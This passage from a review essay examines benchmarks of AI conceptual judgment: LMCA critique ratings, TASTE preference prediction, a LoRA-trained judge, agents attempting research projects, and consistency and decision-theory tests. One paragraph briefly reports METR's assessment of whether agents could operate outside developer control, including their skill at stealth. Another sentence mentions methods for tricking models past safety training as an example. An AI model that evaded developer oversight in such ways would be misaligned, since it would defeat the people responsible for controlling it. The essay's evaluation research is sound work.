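| B, second | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The model that uses only the author correlates 0.97 with the expert, so it scores 97. But it can't tell apart two critiques of the same position, and its weighted ranking error is 0.1, the same as guessing. The last model puts both pairs in the wrong order and has the highest possible ranking error, 0.2, but it scores 88, which is higher than the score of about 85 that a perfect judge would get on LMCA.

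This example is extreme because the author accounts for almost all the variation in quality. But the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever one group of critiques is better on average than another. Comparisons within a position give credit for knowing which group is better only when the position has critiques from both groups. Some positions do, so surface cues can affect the ranking error too.

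A simple check would be to predict the ratings from length, authorship and a few measures of style, then score those predictions under both rules. Cooper and colleagues compared models with random ratings and with a constant rating, but not with such a predictor, so their results don't show how many of a model's points could come from surface cues.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes what happened when researchers trained a model on the experts' ratings.

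Training a model to write out its reasoning before rating would require good written reasoning for every critique, but LMCA contains mostly numbers. So the team had Qwen 3.6-27B answer immediately with a single digit from 0 to 9. Its rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The same critique always gets the same rating this way, so the team also didn't need to average several attempts.

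The team trained a small set of additional weights (a "LoRA adapter"). For each critique, the target was a bell curve over the ten digits:

$$q_d\propto \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \text{loss}=-\sum_{d=0}^{9}q_d\log p_d$$

Here $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the digit scale, $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve, and $p_d$ is the probability the model gives to digit $d$. The curve penalizes a near miss less than a large one, which makes sense because the experts' ratings are uncertain. It also stops the model from matching a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which would work if only the average mattered.

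The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. For each split, they trained the model on the training critiques for three epochs and measured its weighted ranking error on the test critiques. The trained model beat the original in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both Claude models could reason in writing and had three attempts at each critique.

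Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. On one test split, the experts rated 100 critiques 0.1 or less. The table shows how many of these each version of the model rated 0.9 or more.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| A human | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The model could have produced the zeros just by lowering all its ratings, and training it to spread its probability over neighbouring digits discourages extreme ratings anyway. But lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change the order of the critiques, so the better ranking error shows that the model also learned to tell them apart.

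Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers continued for twelve:

| Test critiques | Original model | Three epochs | Twelve epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The error on English critiques fell by about half, although the longer run used 262 training critiques instead of 343. The final error of 0.053 is close to Opus 4.8's 0.050 in the team's separate small evaluation, but it comes from a single run on one split.

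### What the rewrites rule out

One explanation for these results is that the original model rated confident, fluent writing too highly, and training reduced this tendency. An even simpler explanation is that it learned to give low ratings to anything that sounds as if a model wrote it. The improvement on weak human-written critiques is evidence against the second explanation, but only slight evidence, since 10% of 42 is about four critiques.

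To test explanations like these, the researchers had the model rate reworded critiques and Mandarin translations. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model on the reworded critiques, and it rated each one nearly the same as before the rewording. Results were less consistent on the translations, where the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five splits after three epochs. The twelve-epoch run suggests this was partly because training had stopped too early.

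These tests show that the model hadn't just memorised phrases from the training critiques. Cues in English word choice also can't explain the gain on Mandarin text in the longer run.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that other cues survive rewording and translation. A long critique usually stays long, and one that makes four points still makes four. A vague complaint that the position ignores the complexity of the issue remains vague when translated into Mandarin. LMCA's rubric gives such complaints little or no credit, so learning to spot them is useful, but a model could do this without being able to follow a difficult argument.

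The original model's ratings also hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques. If it had been overrating critiques for their polished writing, rewording them should have changed its ratings. So style may not have been the main problem, unless the reworded versions were equally polished.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of other judging tasks, gives some reason to doubt that the model learned to reason better. It found that training judge models on example judgments helped less on tasks where more of the items required reasoning. If LMCA follows the same pattern, a large improvement from a few hundred ratings suggests that many of the corrected mistakes took little reasoning to fix. This is only a loose inference from one set of tasks to another. The gains were concentrated among very weak critiques, which is consistent with this explanation, but those critiques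 also left the most room for improvement.

### Better judgment or one rater's standards?

The researchers conclude that the model already had some ability to judge conceptual arguments and that training brought it out. This is plausible, since a few hundred ratings are unlikely to teach a model much philosophy, but they might be enough to teach it what Cooper counts as a good critique.

Cooper's ratings depend partly on the rubric's conventions, which the training prompt mostly left out. A model could learn these conventions from the ratings and rank critiques more like she does without reasoning any better.

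The rest may be personal. Cooper rated the critique about the two people without legs much lower than her colleagues did, and a judge trained on her ratings might learn to mark down similar appeals to intuition. If researchers then tested the judge against her ratings, this change would count as an improvement.

LMCA already contains data that could help settle this. In the 2025 version, five raters other than Cooper supplied 512 ratings. Researchers could train a model on Cooper's ratings alone, then measure how much closer its predictions move to the other raters' first, independent ratings of the test critiques. If they move about as much towards those ratings as towards Cooper's, the model has learned something the experts share. That might be just the rubric, so the researchers should also give the untrained model the full rubric and see how much of the gain from training remains.

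### Guessing what a particular researcher likes

TASTE explicitly requires imitation, because a model has to predict one researcher's preference. Without examples, though, the model has almost no information about that researcher, and the instruction to predict their preference makes no difference on average. The 19 models Baig and colleagues tested got about 52% of the pairs right whether they were asked to predict a researcher's preference or give their own opinion.

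One model that did have examples of the researchers' scores and comments described a researcher labelled R1 as a conservative scorer who mostly gave 3s, gave 2s to ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data, and kept the rare 4s for things like concrete security measurements. After a discussion with a partner, R1 had also lowered their score to 2 for a proposal similar to one of the two being compared, so the model predicted that R1 would slightly prefer the other. Little of this concerned whether either project would produce useful research.

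With the rubric in both versions, adding examples raised the average accuracy of the 19 models from about 52% to 55%. Twelve models improved and six got worse. This is a small change on 92 pairs, and the examples may also have taught the models something about research. But the researcher R1 supplied the largest share of the answers, so knowing R1's habits could raise a model's score by several points. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the examples had improved the models' research judgment.

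Imitation can still be useful. Baig and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts researchers' judgments well could substitute for their feedback in everyday work. An imitator would be fine for this as long as the researchers are usually right about the kind of proposal in question. It would help much less with a new kind of proposal, where the researchers' habits might mislead them.

### Did GPT-5 copy Cooper's mistakes?

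In LMCA's 52-critique test, GPT-5's ratings were closer to the average rating after the group discussion (a custom loss of 0.169) than to Cooper's first ratings (0.206). If GPT-5 had been good at imitating her first reactions, one might expect the opposite.

However, averaging several people's ratings removes some of their noise, so almost any reasonable predictor will be closer to the average than to one person's first attempt. A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this explains. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. If her errors and GPT-5's were independent and roughly bell-shaped, their sizes would combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

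$$\sqrt{0.169^2+0.123^2}\approx 0.209$$

The actual figure was 0.206, almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so noise alone can explain the gap. The calculation is approximate, because the custom loss combines several kinds of rating and each of the three figures has a margin of error of about 0.03. GPT-5 could have shared some of Cooper's errors without this test detecting it.

The result is still mild evidence that GPT-5 wasn't copying mistakes only Cooper made. That isn't surprising, since the standard prompt contained no examples of her ratings. The test can't detect mistakes all the raters shared, because those would remain in the average even after the discussion.

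The same calculation would be more informative for a judge trained on Cooper's ratings. If its ratings of new critiques were much closer to her first ratings than the formula predicts, it would have learned to reproduce some of her errors.

### Tests that would separate the two

Researchers could also look at items on which raters later changed their minds, since both LMCA and TASTE keep the original scores. Suppose a rater gives a critique 0.8, then realises that they overlooked an interpretation of the position and lowers the rating to 0.3. A model that reasons well should give the critique a score near 0.3, while one that imitates first impressions should give it a score near 0.8.

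Raters may tend to revise extreme ratings towards the middle, in which case a model that rated everything 0.3 would look like a good reasoner on this test. Researchers should therefore compare each model with a constant rating. They should also leave out the revisions Cooper made after comparing her ratings with the models', since these will tend to favour the models.

Even then, a very good imitator of Cooper might pass by predicting what she would think after a second look. To detect this, researchers need critiques that the experts still disagree about after discussion, such as the one about the two people without legs. Nobody knows the right ratings for these, but if a model trained on one expert's ratings moves closer to that expert's ratings on most of them, it has probably learned that person's views.

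Small edits could show whether a model relies on surface cues. A researcher could change one step in a sound critique so that the argument fails, while keeping the length and style the same. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques come close to this, since they differ mainly in which premise is said to contain an "ought". Or the researcher could leave the critique unchanged and edit the position. For example, the infinity objection to utilitarianism should get a much lower rating once the position covers only finite cases. A model that relies on the critique's style would rate it the same both times. Raters would also find these items easier, because they would only have to agree on which version is weaker.

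An even easier test is to hide the position and ask the model to rate the critique alone. The model could still spot some bad critiques from their internal errors or vagueness, but it couldn't judge how much they damage the position. If it scored almost as well without the position, most of its original score would have come from something other than judging how the critique bears on the position.

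Finally, researchers could test a trained judge on critiques by newer models. Most model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, but models should write better ones as their arguing improves. A judge that had learned to give model-written critiques low ratings would then underrate good ones. Experts would first have to rate the new critiques.

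## Do models that predict expert judgments well also do conceptual research well?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing models' LMCA or TASTE scores with the quality of the research those models produce. The evidence is indirect and comes from which parts of research the benchmarks cover and from studies of how well models do the other parts.

### The parts of conceptual research

Someone who wants to know what makes a voting rule fair has to choose a question that might be worth months of work and frame it, for example by deciding whether "fair" means fair to individual voters or to groups of them. They have to come up with arguments for and against particular criteria and judge which arguments succeed. They may later have to give up a criterion they first defended.

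| Part of research | LMCA score | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Not covered | Partly, as a choice between two projects |
| Framing it | Not covered | Partly, since each proposal includes a framing |
| Producing arguments | Not covered | Not covered |
| Judging arguments or plans | One critique at a time | Two plans at a time |
| Revising a view over a long project | Not covered | Not covered |

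The other 40% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index tests consistency and decision theory, again through short answers to questions someone else posed. Jaffe and Sherburn divide empirical research similarly, into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Their benchmark TasteVal covers only designing and interpreting, because it gives every model a fixed problem.

Judging arguments matters to all the other parts of research, since a researcher who can't tell a good argument from a bad one won't know which of their own to keep. So a low LMCA score would be a bad sign for a model's research ability. A high score shows that a model can do something research requires when given finished texts that somebody else selected.

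### Why Opus 5 leads one benchmark and not the other

Claude Opus 5 had the highest CRI score in August 2026, at 73.6, but predicted researchers' preferences correctly on only 51% of TASTE's pairs. Claude Fable 5 led TASTE with 60%. This mismatch looks odd if both benchmarks measure something that conceptual research needs.

TASTE's small size is enough to explain it. The gap between the two models is eight pairs out of 92. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

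$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{92}+\frac{0.51\times0.49}{92}}\approx 0.073$$

so a gap of 9 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. TASTE would need roughly 240 independent pairs before a gap of that size reached two standard errors. The order also reverses when the models give their own opinion, and Fable 5's CRI score includes some of Opus 5's answers.

The same problem affects any comparison across all 19 models on TASTE. Noise in two sets of scores shrinks the correlation between them:

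$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks' scores, meaning the share of the variation between models that isn't noise. Suppose the models' true accuracies on TASTE had a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise had one of about 5. The reliability would be about 0.25, and even if the CRI had no noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.4. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 runs from about −0.07 to 0.72, so a strong link between the two benchmarks could go undetected. TASTE's actual reliability is probably lower than 0.25, because its scores vary about as much as guesses would.

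There are still reasons to expect the abilities to differ. Most of what a rater needs to judge an LMCA critique is in the critique and the position it addresses. Baig and colleagues built TASTE from proposals for empirical projects, which researchers can't judge without guessing how well a technique will work. Those guesses were the most common cause of disagreement among their raters. Novelty also matters more on TASTE, where researchers tended to prefer the more novel proposal, than on LMCA, where raters ignore whether they had already heard an objection. A model with excellent judgment by LMCA's standard could therefore give novelty too little weight on TASTE.

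Researchers could separate the effects of subject matter and type of task by collecting preferences between proposals for philosophical projects. If the models that lead on LMCA did well on these proposals but badly on empirical ones, subject matter would be the likely cause of the gap. If they did badly on both, choosing between plans would probably be a different skill from rating arguments. TASTE would have to be several times larger for this comparison to work.

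### Does judging go with producing?

LMCA can also test how well a model writes critiques, by having a second model grade them. But Cooper and colleagues haven't published the models' critique scores or any figures for how accurate the grading is. So nobody can yet check, even on LMCA's own positions, whether the models that judge critiques best also write the best ones.

A grader with Claude Opus 4's blind spot about the Aunt Dahlia argument would reward a model for writing the bad critique. Two models trained on much the same text may well share such blind spots, so experts would have to rate a sample of the new critiques themselves, especially those the grader scores highest.

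Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether a model applies a concept the same way when writing as when evaluating what it wrote. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. In others, it gives examples of a concept, or deliberately flawed reasoning, then judges whether the result fits the description. They ran 3,951 tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts, and rescaled agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

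Average agreement was 0.89 when models checked a single valid example they had given, and 0.60 when they checked a list of examples. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The models' scores on the original benchmark questions didn't explain the differences. So a model's skill at judging doesn't reliably predict what it will write, at least for models of that generation.

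On medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed, so agreement wasn't a sign of quality either. This is an association across ten models in one field, so it may not hold elsewhere. It could arise because a model with a wrong idea of a symptom can apply that idea both when it gives advice and when it checks the advice.

On small experiments, models seem to be better at proposing ideas than at ranking them. The six models that Kanke tested proposed 415 experiments, and AI judges found 194 of them sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met that standard, but these models' rankings of their own proposals added little or nothing to the order in which they had written them. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1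 Sol wrote two thirds of such experiments, although the four larger models were otherwise about equally good, so the ability to have unusual ideas may be partly separate from the ability to have sound ones. However, AI models made all of these judgments, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested.

### What happens to ratings when someone carries out the idea

TASTE's researchers rated proposals that nobody had carried out. A model that predicted their ratings perfectly would be useful for choosing projects only if the ratings were related to how projects turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this relationship for ideas about language models.

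In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from human researchers and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then recruited researchers to carry out ideas that they assigned at random within each person's preferred topics. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They spent 103 hours on average, could change details of the experiments but not the core method, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores, from 1 to 10:

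| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, they scored lower on all four. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, but the final difference between the groups isn't significant if each idea counts once. So the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it remains unclear whether the human ideas were better.

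A model that reproduced the first ratings exactly would have recommended the AI ideas, but the results of the projects did not support that recommendation. Si and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between individual ideas' scores before and after the projects, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. Some of this weakness must be noise, because a few reviewers' scores measure an idea imprecisely at either stage and there were only 43 projects.

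TASTE's labels may predict outcomes better than these early ratings did, because its researchers discussed the proposals and the team kept only strong preferences, but no one has tested this. Agreement among the researchers doesn't show that they do, since the same kind of plan might impress all of them and later fail.

The result matters less for LMCA. A careful reader of a critique of utilitarianism already has most of the evidence about whether it works, because finding out doesn't require an experiment. The closest equivalent to an experiment would be to let the position's author reply and then see whether experts still give the critique the same rating.

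Experts' preferences can also differ from research value in a more predictable way, because experts may favor ideas like their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered those less novel. Three AI judges' ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings at no more than 0.35 on any measure. A small model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did much better, and 69% of the time it picked the hypothesis that a biologist had rated more novel. But nobody tested the hypotheses, so the trained model may have learned scientists' tastes, including their preference for familiar ideas.

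### Finding a direction and working it out

Models seem better at finding a promising topic than at deciding what to do about it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. A judge model checked whether a proposal and a paper matched on type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer kinds of match counted for more.

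On average, the proposals reached 18% of the level at which the 2026 papers matched one another, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap. The proposals matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

A proposal that matches no paper could be an opportunity that researchers missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and proposals with ideas found in no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the unmatched proposals were missed opportunities, although expected success is the sort of judgment that proved unreliable in the study by Si and colleagues.

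### What happened when agents took on whole projects

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can revise its view over a long project, and agents have done badly at this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data that a certain kind of model receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

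The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, apart from one software fault that the team fixed. Their first hypotheses were similar to those the human authors started with. But they dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests, then settled on less ambitious claims and stuck to them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

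The agents didn't fail mainly because they missed flaws. They could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the paper itself, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, such as that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats.

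LMCA's centrality rating is meant to capture this difference between an objection to the whole argument and an objection to a detail. So the case studies give some reason to think that LMCA tests a skill needed for research. They also suggest that the skill isn't enough. Opus 4.8 had done well at judging arguments in the LMCA project's own small evaluation, but even when the reviewer's criticism was fundamental, the agents narrowed their claims and didn't look for a new approach.

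Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a gap between generating research and verifying it, but they point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have seemed just as perceptive. One of the outside AI reviewing tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this recommendation too much weight.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had their own answers to the same questions. But a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Both papers' questions were largely empirical. A project on a topic like the meaning of fairness would give an agent even less feedback, so agents would probably do no better there.

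METR found that AI agents lag behind experts in judgment in a four-week assessment of agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR was assessing whether agents could operate outside their developers' control, so "judgment" here covers much more than research. The finding supports the claim that models lag where feedback is scarce, but METR didn't test philosophical argument in particular.

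TasteVal provides a more controlled comparison. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Opus 5's efficiency relative to human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, which put the model at a disadvantage, and the drop isn't statistically significant with only four tasks.

### Are the scores distinct from general capability?

If LMCA mostly measures general capability, a model with a high score will probably do better research because it is more capable overall. The benchmark would then add little to what developers already know.

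Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced a simple way to check this for safety benchmarks. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put each test on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is its position along this component:

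$$c_i=\sum_{j} w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). With five models, identical rankings give 1, and swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.9.

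Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, had a correlation of 0.62. A developer could raise either score just by training a bigger model, even though people had presented both as measures of alignment.

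No published analysis seems to apply this method to the CRI. For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report that its ranking of about forty models agrees with those of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks. They don't give a correlation, but it would probably be high, because the models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and almost any reasonable test would rank models that differ so much in general ability in roughly the same order. There are a few exceptions to the agreement. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had a lower error than o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length and released two months later (0.103 against 0.122), though that gap is within the margin of error.

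TasteVal, a newer comparison by Jaffe and Sherburn, plots models' efficiency at running experiments against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. The two were closely related, but the relationship changed with the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Before then, efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with every 4.6 points. So a research skill can follow general capability closely and still start to improve much faster relative to it. A rank correlation could miss such a change because the order of the models could stay the same.

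TASTE would probably pass the *Safetywashing* test, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score near chance despite their strong general results. Passing wouldn't show that TASTE is a good benchmark, because random numbers would pass too. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general capabilities is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. *IdeaTaste* shows another way to get a low correlation. On machine learning systems, when agents could read one another's proposals, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 matched human ideas more than twice as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 (5.95% against 2.32%). The older model may have better taste, or it may write vaguer proposals that are easier to match.

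A more useful test would compare pairs of models that are about equally capable in general but have different LMCA scores. The August 2026 results suggest that such pairs exist, since some companies' best models on many other benchmarks weren't their best on the CRI. Researchers could have both models in each pair write essays on the same unpublished conceptual questions, then have experts grade the essays without knowing which model wrote them. If the model with the higher LMCA score usually wrote the better essay, developers would learn something from LMCA that they can't learn from general benchmarks.

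## What can be measured without expert ratings?

Expert ratings take a long time to collect and reflect the habits of the people who give them. Researchers have therefore also tested whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, whether it can derive answers that follow from the setup of a problem, and whether it can predict the results of experiments or which research other scientists will take up. The Conceptual Reasoning Index already includes a test for each of the first two, though both have less weight than LMCA.

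### Consistency

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's probabilities and preferences obey the rules of logic. Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that insects can suffer (call this claim A), and it answers 0.3. A second copy of the model, which can't see that answer, gives 0.4 to the claim that insects can suffer and that farming them is wrong (A and B). But A is true whenever A and B are both true, so

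$$P(A)=P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ and not }B)\;\ge\;P(A\text{ and }B)$$

The model's two answers imply a probability of −0.1 that insects can suffer and that farming them is fine. This is impossible, so at least one of the answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without having an opinion about insects.

ACCoRD contains close to 14,000 constraints like this one, of 18 types. Models wrote them and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only those count towards the index. Human checks matter because a badly worded item may not have its intended logical form. For example, if the second question used "suffer" in a looser sense, 0.3 and 0.4 could both be reasonable. So ACCoRD still needs people, but they only have to agree on whether one statement follows from another, which is much easier than agreeing on how good an argument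 is.

A score of 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026, even the best models scored well below 100, and the team was very uncertain about when models would reach it.

Someone with poor judgment can still be perfectly consistent. A dogmatist could give a probability of 1 to everything that strict utilitarianism implies and 0 to everything it rules out. If the doctrine doesn't contradict itself, these answers satisfy every rule of probability, because they describe one way the world could be. A dogmatic opponent of utilitarianism could get a perfect score in the same way, and at least one of the two must be badly wrong. Someone who thinks carefully about each question separately might score lower on consistency than both, just because their estimates are a little noisy.

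Some constraints are also easy to satisfy without thinking. A model that answers 0.5 to everything never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, and its probabilities for a claim and its negation always add up to 1. It fails only on constraints that relate more answers to each other, such as the equation above, where 0.5 would have to equal 0.5 plus 0.5. A consistency test therefore needs a good mix of constraints.

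Consistency could still be a useful sign of accuracy, and researchers can check this in forecasting, where the right answers eventually arrive. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasters built from eight language models on ten types of constraint. They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the violation is

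$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

which is 0 when $p$ and $q$ add up to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of about 0.01. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same amount, but their violation is almost six times as large, because small errors matter more for events that are nearly certain.

The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some types of constraint. This is encouraging for ACCoRD, but stronger models probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers until they were consistent. It became more consistent on the targeted constraints but not on others, and its forecasts didn't get more accurate.

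### Questions with derivable answers

DTBench, the index's decision theory test, has questions about agents whose choices someone can predict, or who interact with copies of themselves. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box with a thousand dollars in it. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, which is taking only the closed box ("one-boxing"). Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects, which is taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is already inside.

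Decision theorists disagree about which theory is right, so questions about what you should do in Newcomb's problem have no agreed correct answer. DTBench includes 130 of these attitude questions, but the index leaves them out because scoring them would only reward agreement with one school. Epoch AI records how often each model's answers to them match evidential decision theory, but uses this to describe the model rather than to grade it.

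The other 407 questions test capabilities and have answers that someone can derive. Here is an invented example: "Suppose the predictor is right only 60% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the open box contains $300,000. Which of the two theories recommend taking both boxes?"

Under evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box is worth 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 dollars on average, and taking both is worth 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 300,000 = 700,000 dollars. The theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory always does in this kind of problem. A model that had merely memorised that evidential decision theorists take one box would get this wrong. Supporters of either theory can check the answer without giving up their own view.

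Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Emery Cooper independently checked all the answers, so the test relies on two of the same experts as LMCA. But their preferences matter much less here, because anyone who thinks an answer is wrong can point to the faulty step.

However, questions with derivable answers aren't conceptual questions in the sense that Cooper and colleagues use for LMCA. A model could apply both decision theories flawlessly and still produce nothing useful about which of them an AI system should follow. DTBench also no longer separates the best models well, since Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, with only about eight wrong answers.

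### The results of experiments

Researchers can find out which of two methods works better by trying both. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could predict the better method from descriptions of the two. For example, both methods might be ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety training, and the better one would be the one that succeeds more often.

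The team took each pair of ideas from a single conference paper, because results from different papers may reflect different data or settings. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and the team dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, which people checked against the original papers. At least one idea in each test pair was newer than the training data of GPT-4.1, the main model in the study.

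The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the training pairs and gave it a tool for finding older papers. It also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, to judge 45 of the test pairs.

| Predictor | Test pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with paper search, not fine-tuned | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 | 77% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 | 64.4% |
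| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |

Wen and colleagues' system beat the experts by only seven pairs out of 45, or about 1.5 standard errors, though they call the margin large. The best experts' score of 60% overestimates their skill, because the team picked them by their scores on these same pairs.

They also describe models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. The team asked each model about every pair in both orders and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would get only 25% under this rule, so a score of 51.9% could reflect some ability. The experts answered each pair once, so the rule, if anything, favoured them over the fine-tuned model.

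The experts' answers matched the majority on their topic 75.1% of the time, which is only slightly more than chance. Each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people flipping coins would each match it about 69% of the time. The experts' majority was also right only about as often as a coin flip. Their expectations about which method would work seem to have been a poor guide, at least on these pairs, and TASTE's raters had to rely on similar expectations.

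A model could do well at this task by learning that longer or newer ideas tend to win. To test for such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues compared the system's accuracy on pairs where a shortcut would give the right answer with its accuracy on pairs where it would give the wrong one. Which idea was newer made little difference, and adding the names of famous labs to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. The system slightly favoured longer ideas. The team then had a model suggest hundreds more possible shortcuts. Across the 289 that the team could test, average accuracy was 81.3% where the shortcut helped and 68.5% where it hurt, so the system relies partly on some of these features.

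Finally, the team tried 33 unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project comparing ideas before and after people carried them out. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and it was right on 21 of them (63.6%). This is the cleanest test because no model could have read about the results, but the score is only about 1.5 standard errors better than guessing.

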